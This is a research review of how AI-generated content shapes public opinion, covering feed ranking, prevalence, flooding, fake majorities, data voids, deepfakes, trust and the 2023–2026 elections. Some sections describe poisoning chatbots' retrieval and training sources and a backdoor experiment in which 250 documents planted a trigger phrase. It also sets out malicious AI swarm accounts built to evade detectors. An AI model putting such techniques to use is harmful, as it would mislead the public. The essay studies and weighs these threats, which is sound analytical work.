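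| By engagement, if AI posts attract a tenth as much | 53 | 47 |
| By source, with 80 posts from accounts the reader follows and 20 at random | 82 | 18 |

The example assumes that a post's chance of appearing is proportional to its engagement (likes, comments and shares) and that the accounts the reader follows don't use AI. Ranking by engagement is a weak filter when supply grows this much. It would keep AI down to 10 posts out of 100 only if the average AI post attracted 1/81 as much engagement as the average human one. Ranking by source works better because the new posts compete only for the 20 open places.

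In practice, AI posts seem to attract at least as much engagement as human ones. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored nearly a million LinkedIn posts from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Among posts by the same author, a score 0.1 higher went with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Greater length, fewer links and other features accounted for 92% of this difference. Authors may also use AI for the posts they most want people to see, so the AI may not have caused the extra engagement.

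Platforms also have to use some of their viewers' attention to find out which posts are engaging. If a platform tests every new post on 50 people, 10,000 posts take 500,000 views and 100,000 posts take 5 million. In a simulation of a video platform, *After One-Click Video* (2026) found that such tests could no longer pick out good content once supply had grown more than three to five times. A real platform can also judge posts by the account's past record, which takes no extra views but puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

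A feed full of AI posts doesn't push readers in any particular direction if the posts come from thousands of unconnected senders. If every sender posts ten times as much, each still gets the same share of readers' attention.

### How much AI content people see

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrects for the errors of AI detectors. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 10% for English-language pages in July 2026. The likely reasons for the gap are that Bestvater and colleagues counted only pages with significant signs of AI and did not adjust for pages the detector missed. Language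 can't explain it, since Visokay and colleagues found that AI text was more common in English.

The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Graphite, a marketing firm, reports in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that AI has written about half of new English-language articles since early 2025.

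People see much less AI-generated content than its volume suggests. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the few hundred websites that other important sites link to most, compared with 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local groups and individuals. In June 2025, AI had written 14% of the articles in Google's results and 7% of those ranked first, according to Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*. The gap is wider in music. AI made 44% of the new tracks uploaded to the streaming service Deezer, but these tracks got 1 to 3% of streams, and Deezer classed 85% of those streams as fraudulent (Music Business Worldwide). Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so their low share of streams reflects that policy as well as listeners' tastes.

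The best measure of how much AI-written text people see on social media comes from Pangram, which makes an AI detector. Its browser extension checked about a million posts of at least 50 words as users scrolled past them between April and June 2026. AI had written 13.8% of them, according to *As social networks fill up with AI slop*. The Decoder gives the breakdown by platform.

| Platform | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
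|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Pangram's chief executive told 404 Media, in *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, that these figures are probably too low, because people who install an AI detector tend to avoid AI content. But these users may also spend more time than others on sites where AI writing is common, which would make the figures too high. Many posts on X and Reddit are also shorter than 50 words.

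Little of this content is necessarily political. On LinkedIn, the fifth of users who relied on AI most wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the fifth who relied on it least. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025), an earlier study of Reddit, found that AI's share of long comments in the main politics forum did not exceed 1.28% in any month from 2022 to 2024. The study counted only comments that its detector rated as almost certainly AI-generated, so the true share was probably higher.

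### Crowding out other speech

A flood of messages can help its sender without persuading anyone. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, described how this works in *Censored* (2018). A government that can't delete all criticism can bury what remains under other material, since most people won't search for it. In the formula for lasting shift, flooding reduces the reach of opponents' messages.

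Suppose 200 people post about a protest, and a reader looks at 20 posts under its hashtag. If 1,800 irrelevant posts use the same hashtag, only about two of the 20 will be about the protest.

The best evidence on flooding is observational. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) analysed leaked emails from a Chinese district's propaganda office and estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Hardly any of the posts argued with critics. Most praised the country or its system of government, and they came in bursts when protest seemed likely. Fabricated posts made up about one in 178 posts on commercial sites, too few to bury much on an average day, so any effect must have depended on the timing. The study did not measure whether readers saw less criticism as a result.

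AI makes such bursts cheaper, and it can word every post differently so that the posts don't look like copies. But flooding fails when readers go straight to sources they know. The protesters' followers will still see their posts if the platform ranks by source. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) points out a drawback of this defence. If platforms and readers rely on follower counts and verification badges, attention moves towards celebrities and big organisations and away from ordinary people.

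### Repeating a claim until it feels true

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, probably because familiar statements are easier to process. Alice Dechêne and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies of this illusory truth effect and found that repetition raised truth ratings by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Most of the statements were trivia, about which people had little other evidence.

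Repeating a claim makes it seem truer, but each repetition adds less. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that the second exposure produced the largest increase in perceived truth. A campaign therefore gets most of the benefit by the time a reader has seen its claim twice.

When many senders use AI, the pool of posts grows, and it becomes harder to get a reader to see a claim even twice. If a reader sees 100 posts at random from a pool of 10,000, a claim must appear in 200 posts for the reader to see it twice on average. In a pool of 100,000, it must appear in 2,000. AI can easily write 2,000 versions, but the reader will still see the claim only twice on average, the same as before the pool grew.

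Repetition also works less well on some claims and some readers. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand (2018) found that a single earlier exposure made false news headlines seem more accurate, but had no effect on absurd statements, such as that the Earth is a perfect square. Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2020) found that repetition did not make a claim seem truer if people had judged its accuracy when they first saw it and knew enough to do so. People who scroll quickly through a crowded feed are unlikely to make that judgment.

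### False signs of a majority

People often treat others' opinions as evidence, which is reasonable if those people reached their opinions independently. Fifty accounts run by one person provide only one person's worth of evidence, but readers are bad at allowing for a common source even when they can see it. Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil (2019) found that people were about as confident in a claim when several articles relied on the same original source as when each had its own.

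In the best field experiment on false popularity, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) randomly gave a single fake vote to some of 101,281 comments on a news-sharing site. A fake upvote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to vote it up, and it raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. A few fake upvotes can therefore increase a message's reach on platforms that rank comments by score.

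The experiment measured votes, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their opinion of the subject. The effect appeared in comments about politics and business but not in those about general news. False majorities should be least convincing where people already know how opinion divides. A supportive comment thread would convince few Americans that nearly everyone backs one presidential candidate, but it might well convince people that nearly everyone backs a zoning plan.

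### Coordinated AI accounts

Schroeder and colleagues combine these mechanisms in their argument about AI swarms. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a common goal in varied language, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. Older networks of automated accounts often posted identical text on a schedule, which made them easier to detect.

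Schroeder and colleagues describe most of the harms as conditional. The table shows which parts of their argument researchers have observed and which are forecasts.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Language models can write persuasive text cheaply | Observed in experiments |
| One operator runs thousands of AI accounts that coordinate and remember | The abilities exist in research systems; their use in a swarm on this scale is a forecast |
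| The accounts join communities and evade detectors that look for similar behaviour | Forecast |
| They test millions of messages and spread the most successful | Forecast |
| Readers mistake the accounts' agreement for public opinion and move towards it | Researchers have observed social influence; the effect of swarms is a forecast |
| Fabricated text enters the material that chatbots learn from | Attempts observed, effect disputed |
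| Harassment silences critics, and doubts about courts and elections make emergency rule acceptable | Forecast |

Sceptics such as Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that demand and distribution limit the influence of misinformation in general far more than supply does. Schroeder and colleagues themselves give an example that supports this. In the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to human operators being expensive and slow to adapt. But if a small group saw most of the content, producing more of it at lower cost would mainly give that group more to read.

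Swarms would differ from the 2016 operation if they could change which posts people are shown as well as how many posts exist. Platforms use likes, replies and follows to estimate demand, and AI accounts can produce all three. A platform that ranks by engagement might then recommend the swarm's posts to people who never looked for them. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about demand would not apply in that case, because the platform would be measuring fake demand.

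Whether this works depends largely on how well platforms detect fake accounts. LinkedIn told Fortune (2026) that it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day, but that figure doesn't show how many get through. Schroeder and colleagues argue that platforms have mixed motives, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, but platforms also lose money if real users leave. The most useful evidence would be the share of views and recommendations that still goes to coordinated accounts after a platform removes the ones it can find. Outside researchers can rarely measure that without the platform's help.

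### Data voids

In a data void, a topic on which reliable material is scarce, the supply of content limits what people see. A single page can reach everyone who looks up the topic, even if the rest of the web is saturated.

Searching online to check a news story can mislead people. Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge recent news articles, some of them false, and encouraged a random group to search online first. In one experiment, searching made people 19% more likely to rate a false article as true. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. Propaganda should therefore lose most of its advantage once reliable outlets cover the subject and search engines rank them first.

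Chatbots that search the web can also be misled when little has been published on a topic. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their hot-dog eating, with the journalist at number one. Within a day, leading chatbots were repeating it. This topic was easy to manipulate because nobody had a reason to publish a rival ranking, but many questions about a town council or a minor candidate are almost as poorly covered.

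When someone fills a data void, a search topic that few other pages cover, AI summaries and chatbots can now carry their claims to people who would never have opened the page itself. About 60% of Americans say they read AI-generated summaries of search results, according to ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* cites a Reuters Institute survey that found 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news.

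### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through their sources is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites with few human readers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had concluded that the network was aimed at chatbots rather than people. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

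Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots, repeating each question from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and about two thirds of those came from Gemini. Pravda sites were mentioned in 8% of the answers, most of which called the claim unverified or linked it to disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

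All 34 answers that mentioned Pravda were responses to narrow questions about details that few other outlets had covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was a lack of reliable information rather than deliberate "grooming" of the chatbots, but the two explanations are compatible. A propagandist who invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia creates a subject that no one else has written about and then supplies the only information on it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create such gaps artificially. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, also describes the propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information.

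There is still disagreement about how often ordinary users ask the questions that produce such answers. Alyukov and colleagues think they rarely do, which is plausible for detailed questions about invented stories. But their test was small. It used 13 questions, all in English, only three of which were about widely debunked claims, and the chatbots date from the spring of 2025.

Attempts to plant propaganda in chatbots' sources have continued. OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) describes "Project 2026", in which a Kremlin-linked agency set up thousands of fake websites and copies of Wikipedia to influence search engines and chatbots. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, July 2026) reports that researchers again found chatbots citing such material. But a chatbot can cite a site while rejecting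 its claims, as the Pravda answers showed.

### Poisoning the training data

A chatbot's developer can block it from retrieving a propaganda site, but text that the model learned during training is much harder to remove. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, an archive that many developers use for training, and found that it held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release contains roughly 2 billion items, so 40,000 articles are a tiny share, but they could still be a large part of what the archive holds on an obscure subject.

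DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorised propaganda by giving an older open model from Meta the first sentence of an article and asking it to continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But volume alone clearly doesn't get material into a model. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, and some Chinese propaganda sites failed to get in because the archive's software could not read their text.

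A model that can reproduce a text also may not treat its claims as true or repeat them when a user asks a question. DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model with 13 billion parameters, but that experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing how a model describes a well-documented war would probably take far more documents, because thousands of others would contradict the planted ones.

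### When rivals both use AI

If two rival campaigns both use AI, their extra messages may cancel each other out, but everyone else's messages get less attention. Suppose campaigns A and B each produce 1,000 of 10,000 posts, and a reader sees 100 at random. On average, the reader sees 10 posts from each campaign and 80 from everyone else.

| | Campaign A | Campaign B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
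| Neither uses AI | 10.0 | 10.0 | 80.0 |
| Both post ten times as much | 35.7 | 35.7 | 28.6 |
| Only A posts ten times as much | 52.6 | 5.3 | 42.1 |

When A and B both expand their output, neither gains on the other, but the reader sees nearly two thirds fewer posts from everyone else. When only A expands, B loses almost half its audience even though it changed nothing. Ranking posts by source limits these losses. If 80 of the 100 places go to unaffiliated accounts the reader follows, A's tenfold increase gets it about 11 places instead of 53.

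Equal numbers of messages don't guarantee equal effects either. In experiments on competing messages written by people, stronger arguments often had more influence, and when time passed between messages, the most recent one often did too.

Whether rival campaigns cancel each other out also depends on how they work. Two campaigns that flood a feed don't cancel out, because both bury other people's posts. Two that fake majority support for opposing views may offset each other if readers see both. A data void, where a search turns up little relevant content, is the easiest to counter, since one accurate, well-ranked page may be enough to fill it.

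Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-intentioned swarms could neutralise malicious ones. They argue that social media rewards outrage and that honest campaigns won't impersonate people. In research on AI conversations, chatbots that made things up were no more persuasive than others, which suggests that honesty doesn't make arguments less persuasive. But it does make it harder to create the appearance of a majority, because a campaign that labels its accounts as automated can't pass them off as citizens.

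The best model gives one side a fairly modest advantage, since the most persuasive model in Chen and colleagues' later experiments moved opinion only about 1.6 times as far as the least persuasive. Privileged access to a platform could matter far more. An owner who doubled the visibility of one side's posts would give that side a larger advantage than the best model would, and could raise their visibility much further. The imbalance is greatest where a government controls the platforms, because it can flood them with its own messages and stop its opponents from replying.

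## How AI content affects trust in true information

Most AI content probably doesn't change anyone's mind about its subject. It could still do harm if people who have seen a lot of it, or heard a lot about it, begin to doubt accurate reports. In the formula for lasting shift, this doubt would reduce the effect per person of every truthful message, including messages from people who never use AI.

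Doubt is useful when it lowers belief in false claims but not in true ones, as better discernment does. General distrust lowers belief in both. Researchers can't distinguish discernment from distrust by measuring only belief in false claims, because both lower it.

### When doubt causes more errors than it prevents

Most news is true. *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation* (Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that disinformation makes up 1% to 6% of what the average person sees in the United States and Europe. Suppose a reader sees 95 true reports and five false ones, and at first believes 80% of the true reports and 40% of the false ones.

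| | True reports disbelieved | False reports believed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Better discernment: belief in false reports falls by 20 points | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| General distrust: belief in all reports falls by 20 points | 38 | 1 | 39 |

General distrust prevents one error and causes 19 new ones.

A warning can improve discernment, which researchers often measure as belief in true claims minus belief in false ones, and still leave people worse informed. If a reader saw 95 true reports and 5 false ones, and a warning cut belief in the false reports by 30 percentage points and in the true ones by 10, discernment would rise by 20 points, but the reader would make 29 errors instead of 21. With this mix of news, a warning has to reduce belief in falsehoods 19 times as much as belief in truths to keep the number of errors the same.

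Some errors do more harm than others, though. Believing one false rumour about a medicine may do more damage than doubting a dozen accurate stories. False reports may also be much more common in a crisis. If half of all reports were false, general distrust would prevent as many errors as it caused.

### The liar's dividend

Politicians can exploit doubt about what is real. Because convincing fakes exist, a person can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, and the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that person gains. The tactic is older than today's AI tools. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of him insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic.

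*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether such claims work by running five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals, in which a politician who had since left office said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented statement that the story was false or the video a deepfake (a fake recording made with AI). One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

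After text reports, stressing uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 SD and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21 SD. In the earliest experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either statement. Even people from the opposing party became more supportive. After videos, stressing uncertainty had no detectable effect. Blaming opponents also had no detectable effect in 2021, but it raised support by 0.14 SD in November 2022. By then more people had heard of deepfakes, but the midterm elections had also just happened, which may have made participants more partisan.

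The dividend therefore appeared mainly with text, which people can fake without AI. It is also unclear how much the dividend depends on fakes existing, since politicians have always been able to deny things. In one experiment with text reports, Schiff and colleagues found that claiming misinformation raised support by 0.06 SD more than a plain denial did, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.17). They point out that plain denials may also work better now than they once did, which their experiment could not test.

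Video may offer less protection than these results suggest. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine video of an American politician slurring words in a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology and were more inclined to think the video was fake.

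This comparison exaggerates the dividend, because an apology confirms the misconduct. Silence or a plain denial would have been a better baseline. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, the belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Still, they collected their data in early 2024, when deepfakes were more realistic and more familiar than during Schiff and colleagues' experiments, and German participants were unlikely to have seen the videos before.

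Neither team found that a politician's false claim reduced trust in the media compared with silence. The German experiment also showed no reduction compared with an apology. Schiff and colleagues found trust 0.12 SD lower after a false claim than after an apology, but an apology may raise trust by confirming that reporters got the story right. A single lie of this kind seems to help the politician without measurably reducing trust in news in general. Nobody has tested the effect of hearing such lies every week.

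### Warnings that make people doubt the truth

Efforts to protect people from falsehoods can also make them doubt accurate claims. The best-known evidence was collected in autumn 2022, before generative AI became widespread. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two social media posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. The 6,127 participants, including a control group, then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

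Among Americans, fact-checks that named the source of a falsehood lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 points and of true claims by 0.11. Typical news coverage of misinformation made people doubt true claims almost as much as false ones, lowering ratings by 0.13 and 0.14 points respectively. If people's errors change in proportion to these ratings, the fact-checks would do more good than harm only where at least 23% of claims were false, and the news coverage only where at least about 47% were. These thresholds are rough because the effects are uncertain, but both are far above the 1% to 6% that Dobber and colleagues cite.

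Results in Poland were similar, while in Hong Kong no intervention had a statistically significant effect. Most of the interventions did not change trust in institutions such as the media. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. One warning therefore does little lasting harm, although people who see warnings constantly may not have time to recover between them.

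Warnings about AI seem to have similar effects. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed a two-minute video to some of their 897 participants, all Canadian adults. It explained how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. All participants then judged whether the events in eight news items, half of them fake, had really happened. The video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16%, or about 4 percentage points, but did not make people better at telling real items from fake ones.

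That evidence is fairly weak. The test treated each person's eight answers as if they came from separate people, which tends to make chance differences look significant. When Tulin and colleagues calculated each person's overall tendency to answer "fake", the groups did not differ significantly (P = 0.12).

Teaching people how to spot fakes may not lower their trust in real content. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), training improved people's ability to tell deepfakes from real images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in the real ones. But the flaws that reveal a fake tend to disappear as image generators improve, so people would need new training often.

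### AI content or alarm about AI

The Canadian participants had watched an explanation of what AI can do, so the experiment tested the effect of a warning rather than of seeing AI content in a feed. If AI content itself causes distrust, platforms could help by removing it, but if alarm causes distrust, campaigns to raise awareness of AI content could make things worse.

In June 2023, Dobber and colleagues had 658 Dutch adults read either an unrelated article or one of five articles about generative AI. An alarmist article lowered trust in journalism by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and one that emphasised what society could lose lowered it by 0.35. Neutral, optimistic and reassuring articles had no clear effect. These results are only weak evidence that tone matters more than subject, because direct comparisons between the articles about AI found no significant differences.

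People who read the alarmist article lost some trust in journalists, perhaps because they took it as a criticism of the media in general, but they did not become noticeably less certain about which news pictures were real.

There is less evidence about the effect of AI content itself. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, showed 100 people either clearly disclosed AI-generated videos or human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. Those who had first seen AI videos doubted the later videos' authenticity more and were less confident in their own judgments. But a realistic video with a disclosure also shows viewers how good AI has become, much as a warning does. An experiment could separate the effect of AI content from that of a warning by showing some people undisclosed AI videos, giving others a warning with no videos, and giving a third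 group both.

Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an earlier experiment with a deceptive deepfake video. People who were unsure whether the video was real trusted news on social media less afterwards, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier trust. The researchers did not randomly assign people to be unsure, so something else about those people may explain the difference.

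### Demand for trusted news

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of many experiments, found that on average people do not reliably distinguish AI-generated content from human work better than chance. Even if they could, they would not know whether the content was true, since plenty of AI-written text is accurate. Readers who can't judge an item by its appearance can still judge it by its source, so sources with good records may become more valuable.

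Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) tested this with readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper, in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. In their model, readers choose between outlets based on how accurate they expect each to be. AI fakes make every outlet less reliable, but those that check their material lose less reliability. Readers may therefore trust such an outlet less and still use it more, because the alternatives have lost more reliability.

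In February and March 2025, the newspaper randomly assigned 17,199 readers to one of two quizzes. One quiz asked them to pick out AI-generated pictures, and readers got 28% of the answers right. The other asked in which countries similar photographs were taken, and readers got 88% right. The table shows the effect of the AI quiz compared with the geography quiz, using updated figures from Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026).

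| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | +0.31 SD |
| Trust in news outlets and social media platforms | −0.05 SD |
| Daily visits to the newspaper's site, first three days | +2.5% |
| Daily visits, days 16 to 20 | +0.7% (could easily be chance) |
| Readers still subscribing after five months | +1.2 percentage points (0.3 to 2.1) |

In the 2025 version of the research, the estimated fall in trust was 0.1 standard deviations. Trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung also fell, but only by 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.05 for the tabloid Bild. Cancellations fell by nearly a third, but the researchers could track only 6,158 subscribers and few of them cancelled, so the difference was fewer than 40 subscriptions.

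The AI quiz was also much harder than the geography quiz, so both its subject and the experience of failing it may have affected readers. Among people who took the geography quiz, those who found it hard behaved no differently from those who found it easy. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, though the researchers did not assign difficulty at random.

These readers were unusually loyal. About 94% subscribed, and on average they rated their trust in the newspaper 2.9 out of 3. The rise in visits came from heavy readers. Light readers showed no increase, although the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out a rise of 20%. The quiz did not change how much people said they would pay for news. In the Dutch experiment, which drew on the general population, alarming articles about AI did not increase people's intention to use journalism either. Doubt about online content may therefore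 lead people back to an outlet they already trust, while those who trust no outlet may follow the news less.

The quiz, like the Canadian video, tested awareness of AI. It did not change how many fakes readers saw. In a separate survey in February 2026, Campante and colleagues found no lasting effect on concern or trust. They have also run a larger experiment, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), in which about 50,000 subscribers could read an article on how to recognise deepfake videos. Comparing them with subscribers who received a different article or no email should show whether practical advice also keeps readers loyal.

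### What long-term data would show

A fall in trust since ChatGPT's release would not be enough to show that AI caused it. Trust was already low in 2021 and 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, when only 23% to 33% of the participants in Schiff and colleagues' control groups said they trusted the media. Polls about "the media" also don't separate general distrust from better judgment of sources, since people who have learned to reject bad sources may report less trust.

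Researchers would get better evidence by following the same people for several years and regularly asking them to judge new sets of true and false reports. They would also need to record how much AI content each person saw and how many warnings about it they saw. Tulin and colleagues suggest getting these records from data that users donate or that platforms share with researchers under European law.

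If AI content causes general distrust, belief in true reports should fall after people start seeing more of it, and fall most for the kinds of material that AI has only recently been able to fake well. For instance, belief in genuine video should fall more than belief in text after realistic video generators become common. If alarm about AI fakes causes the distrust, belief should fall as news coverage of them increases, even among people who rarely see any. The order of events matters because people who already distrust the news may choose feeds with more AI content.

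These comparisons should also include countries at war or with weak institutions. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, notes that little research covers places where people have limited trust in institutions and limited knowledge of AI. The Süddeutsche Zeitung result depends on readers having a trusted newspaper to turn to.

A platform could provide the most convincing test by filtering AI posts out of a random group's feeds for several months, much as Meta removed political advertisements in 2020. It could hide stories about AI fakes from a second group and leave a control group's feeds unchanged. If belief in true reports rose only in the first group, that would show that AI posts themselves reduce trust, while a rise only in the second would show that stories about fakes do.

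## What recent elections and influence operations show

Nearly half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024. Researchers and fact-checkers who looked for AI-made falsehoods during these elections found few, although many commentators had predicted that such falsehoods would disrupt the voting. The table gives some of the counts Simon and Altay collected.

| Place or organisation | What people counted | Share involving AI |
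|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content examined by fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Misinformation identified by fact-checkers | under 1% |
| Logically Facts | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

Campaigns often used AI openly. In Indonesia, the party Golkar published a video of an AI-generated Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates (NPR, 2024). Three candidates for US president offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, according to the Social Science Research Council, and none won. The New York Times' *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) reports that fewer than one person in ten picked up an automated call, whether the voice was AI or human, and that most people who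 answered one candidate's AI calls hung up within seconds.

The counts in the table cover only what people can recognise as AI. A fact-checker may spot a fake video of a politician but usually can't tell whether a language model wrote a misleading post, and has no reason to examine a one-sided message that is accurate. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones. They argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the polls would probably have differed from the results. But persuasion would cause such a gap only if it happened after the last polls. If AI had changed people's minds in September, the October polls would already have included the change and matched the result.

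### Fakes in the last days of a campaign

A fake that appears just before the vote is more likely to make the result differ from the polls. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording that seemed to implicate the leading pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral. The pro-Russian candidate, Robert Fico, won, and some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. Simon and Altay cite researchers who think distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia explain the result better than the recording does.

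Ireland had a similar case with the opposite outcome. Days before the presidential election of October 2025, a deepfake imitating a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly won with 63% of the vote. The video didn't stop her from winning, but it may have slightly reduced her margin, just as Fico might have won without the recording.

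### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

AI advertising became common in the United States during the 2026 midterm elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, estimates that campaigns spent over $137 million on ads they made or enhanced with AI, compared with $50,000 in 2024 (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*).

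Some of that growth may come from closer attention. The project introduced its count of AI advertisements in May 2026, when it found at least $19.7 million of spending on them (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By September it had identified 164 advertisements, 69% of which did not disclose that they used AI (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). No federal rule requires disclosure, so the true total must be higher.

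Even so, $137 million is a small part of what campaigns and outside groups spent on advertising, which *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) puts at more than $10 billion, citing the tracking firm AdImpact. Most of the $137 million also went to showing the advertisements rather than making them, so it is a poor guide to AI's marginal impact.

AI did let campaigns show scenes they could not have filmed. In Texas, the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton ran an advertisement in which his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, appeared to rewrite the Book of Genesis. Dale Leal reports that it put Talarico's real remarks in an invented setting, and that a notice about AI appeared after 20 seconds.

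Republicans accounted for 88% of the spending on AI advertisements. Democratic strategists told Shuham that voters' concerns about the cost of living, corporate power and authenticity outweighed any advantage from synthetic video. Talarico used the AI advertisements against Paxton in one of his own, walking past televisions that were playing them and saying he did not need AI because the truth about Paxton was bad enough. Another carried the line "Made by humans, not AI."

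In a poll of 1,568 people, about nine in ten likely voters called it completely unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, with or without a disclosure. This suggests a backlash is possible, but people can disapprove of an attack and still think less of its target.

### Whether the advertisements worked

In March, political strategists and experts thought AI advertisements appeared to be effective, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026). *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) was published by NPR after the election. NPR's summary bases the claim that the ads didn't sway voters on the judgement of Republican strategists rather than on an experiment or a poll. After heavy losses, the strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements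 and had yet to try many things.

Those losses are poor evidence that the advertisements failed. Republicans were in trouble before most of the advertisements ran. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) called their majorities in Congress "imperiled" in April. Without AI, they might have lost by more, or by less if the advertisements put voters off.

Talarico won, although NPR described him as one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes. His win doesn't show whether the deepfakes reduced his vote, because campaigns spend most on attacking opponents who might win. Even if every AI advertisement took some votes from its target, the most targeted candidates could still do better than average.

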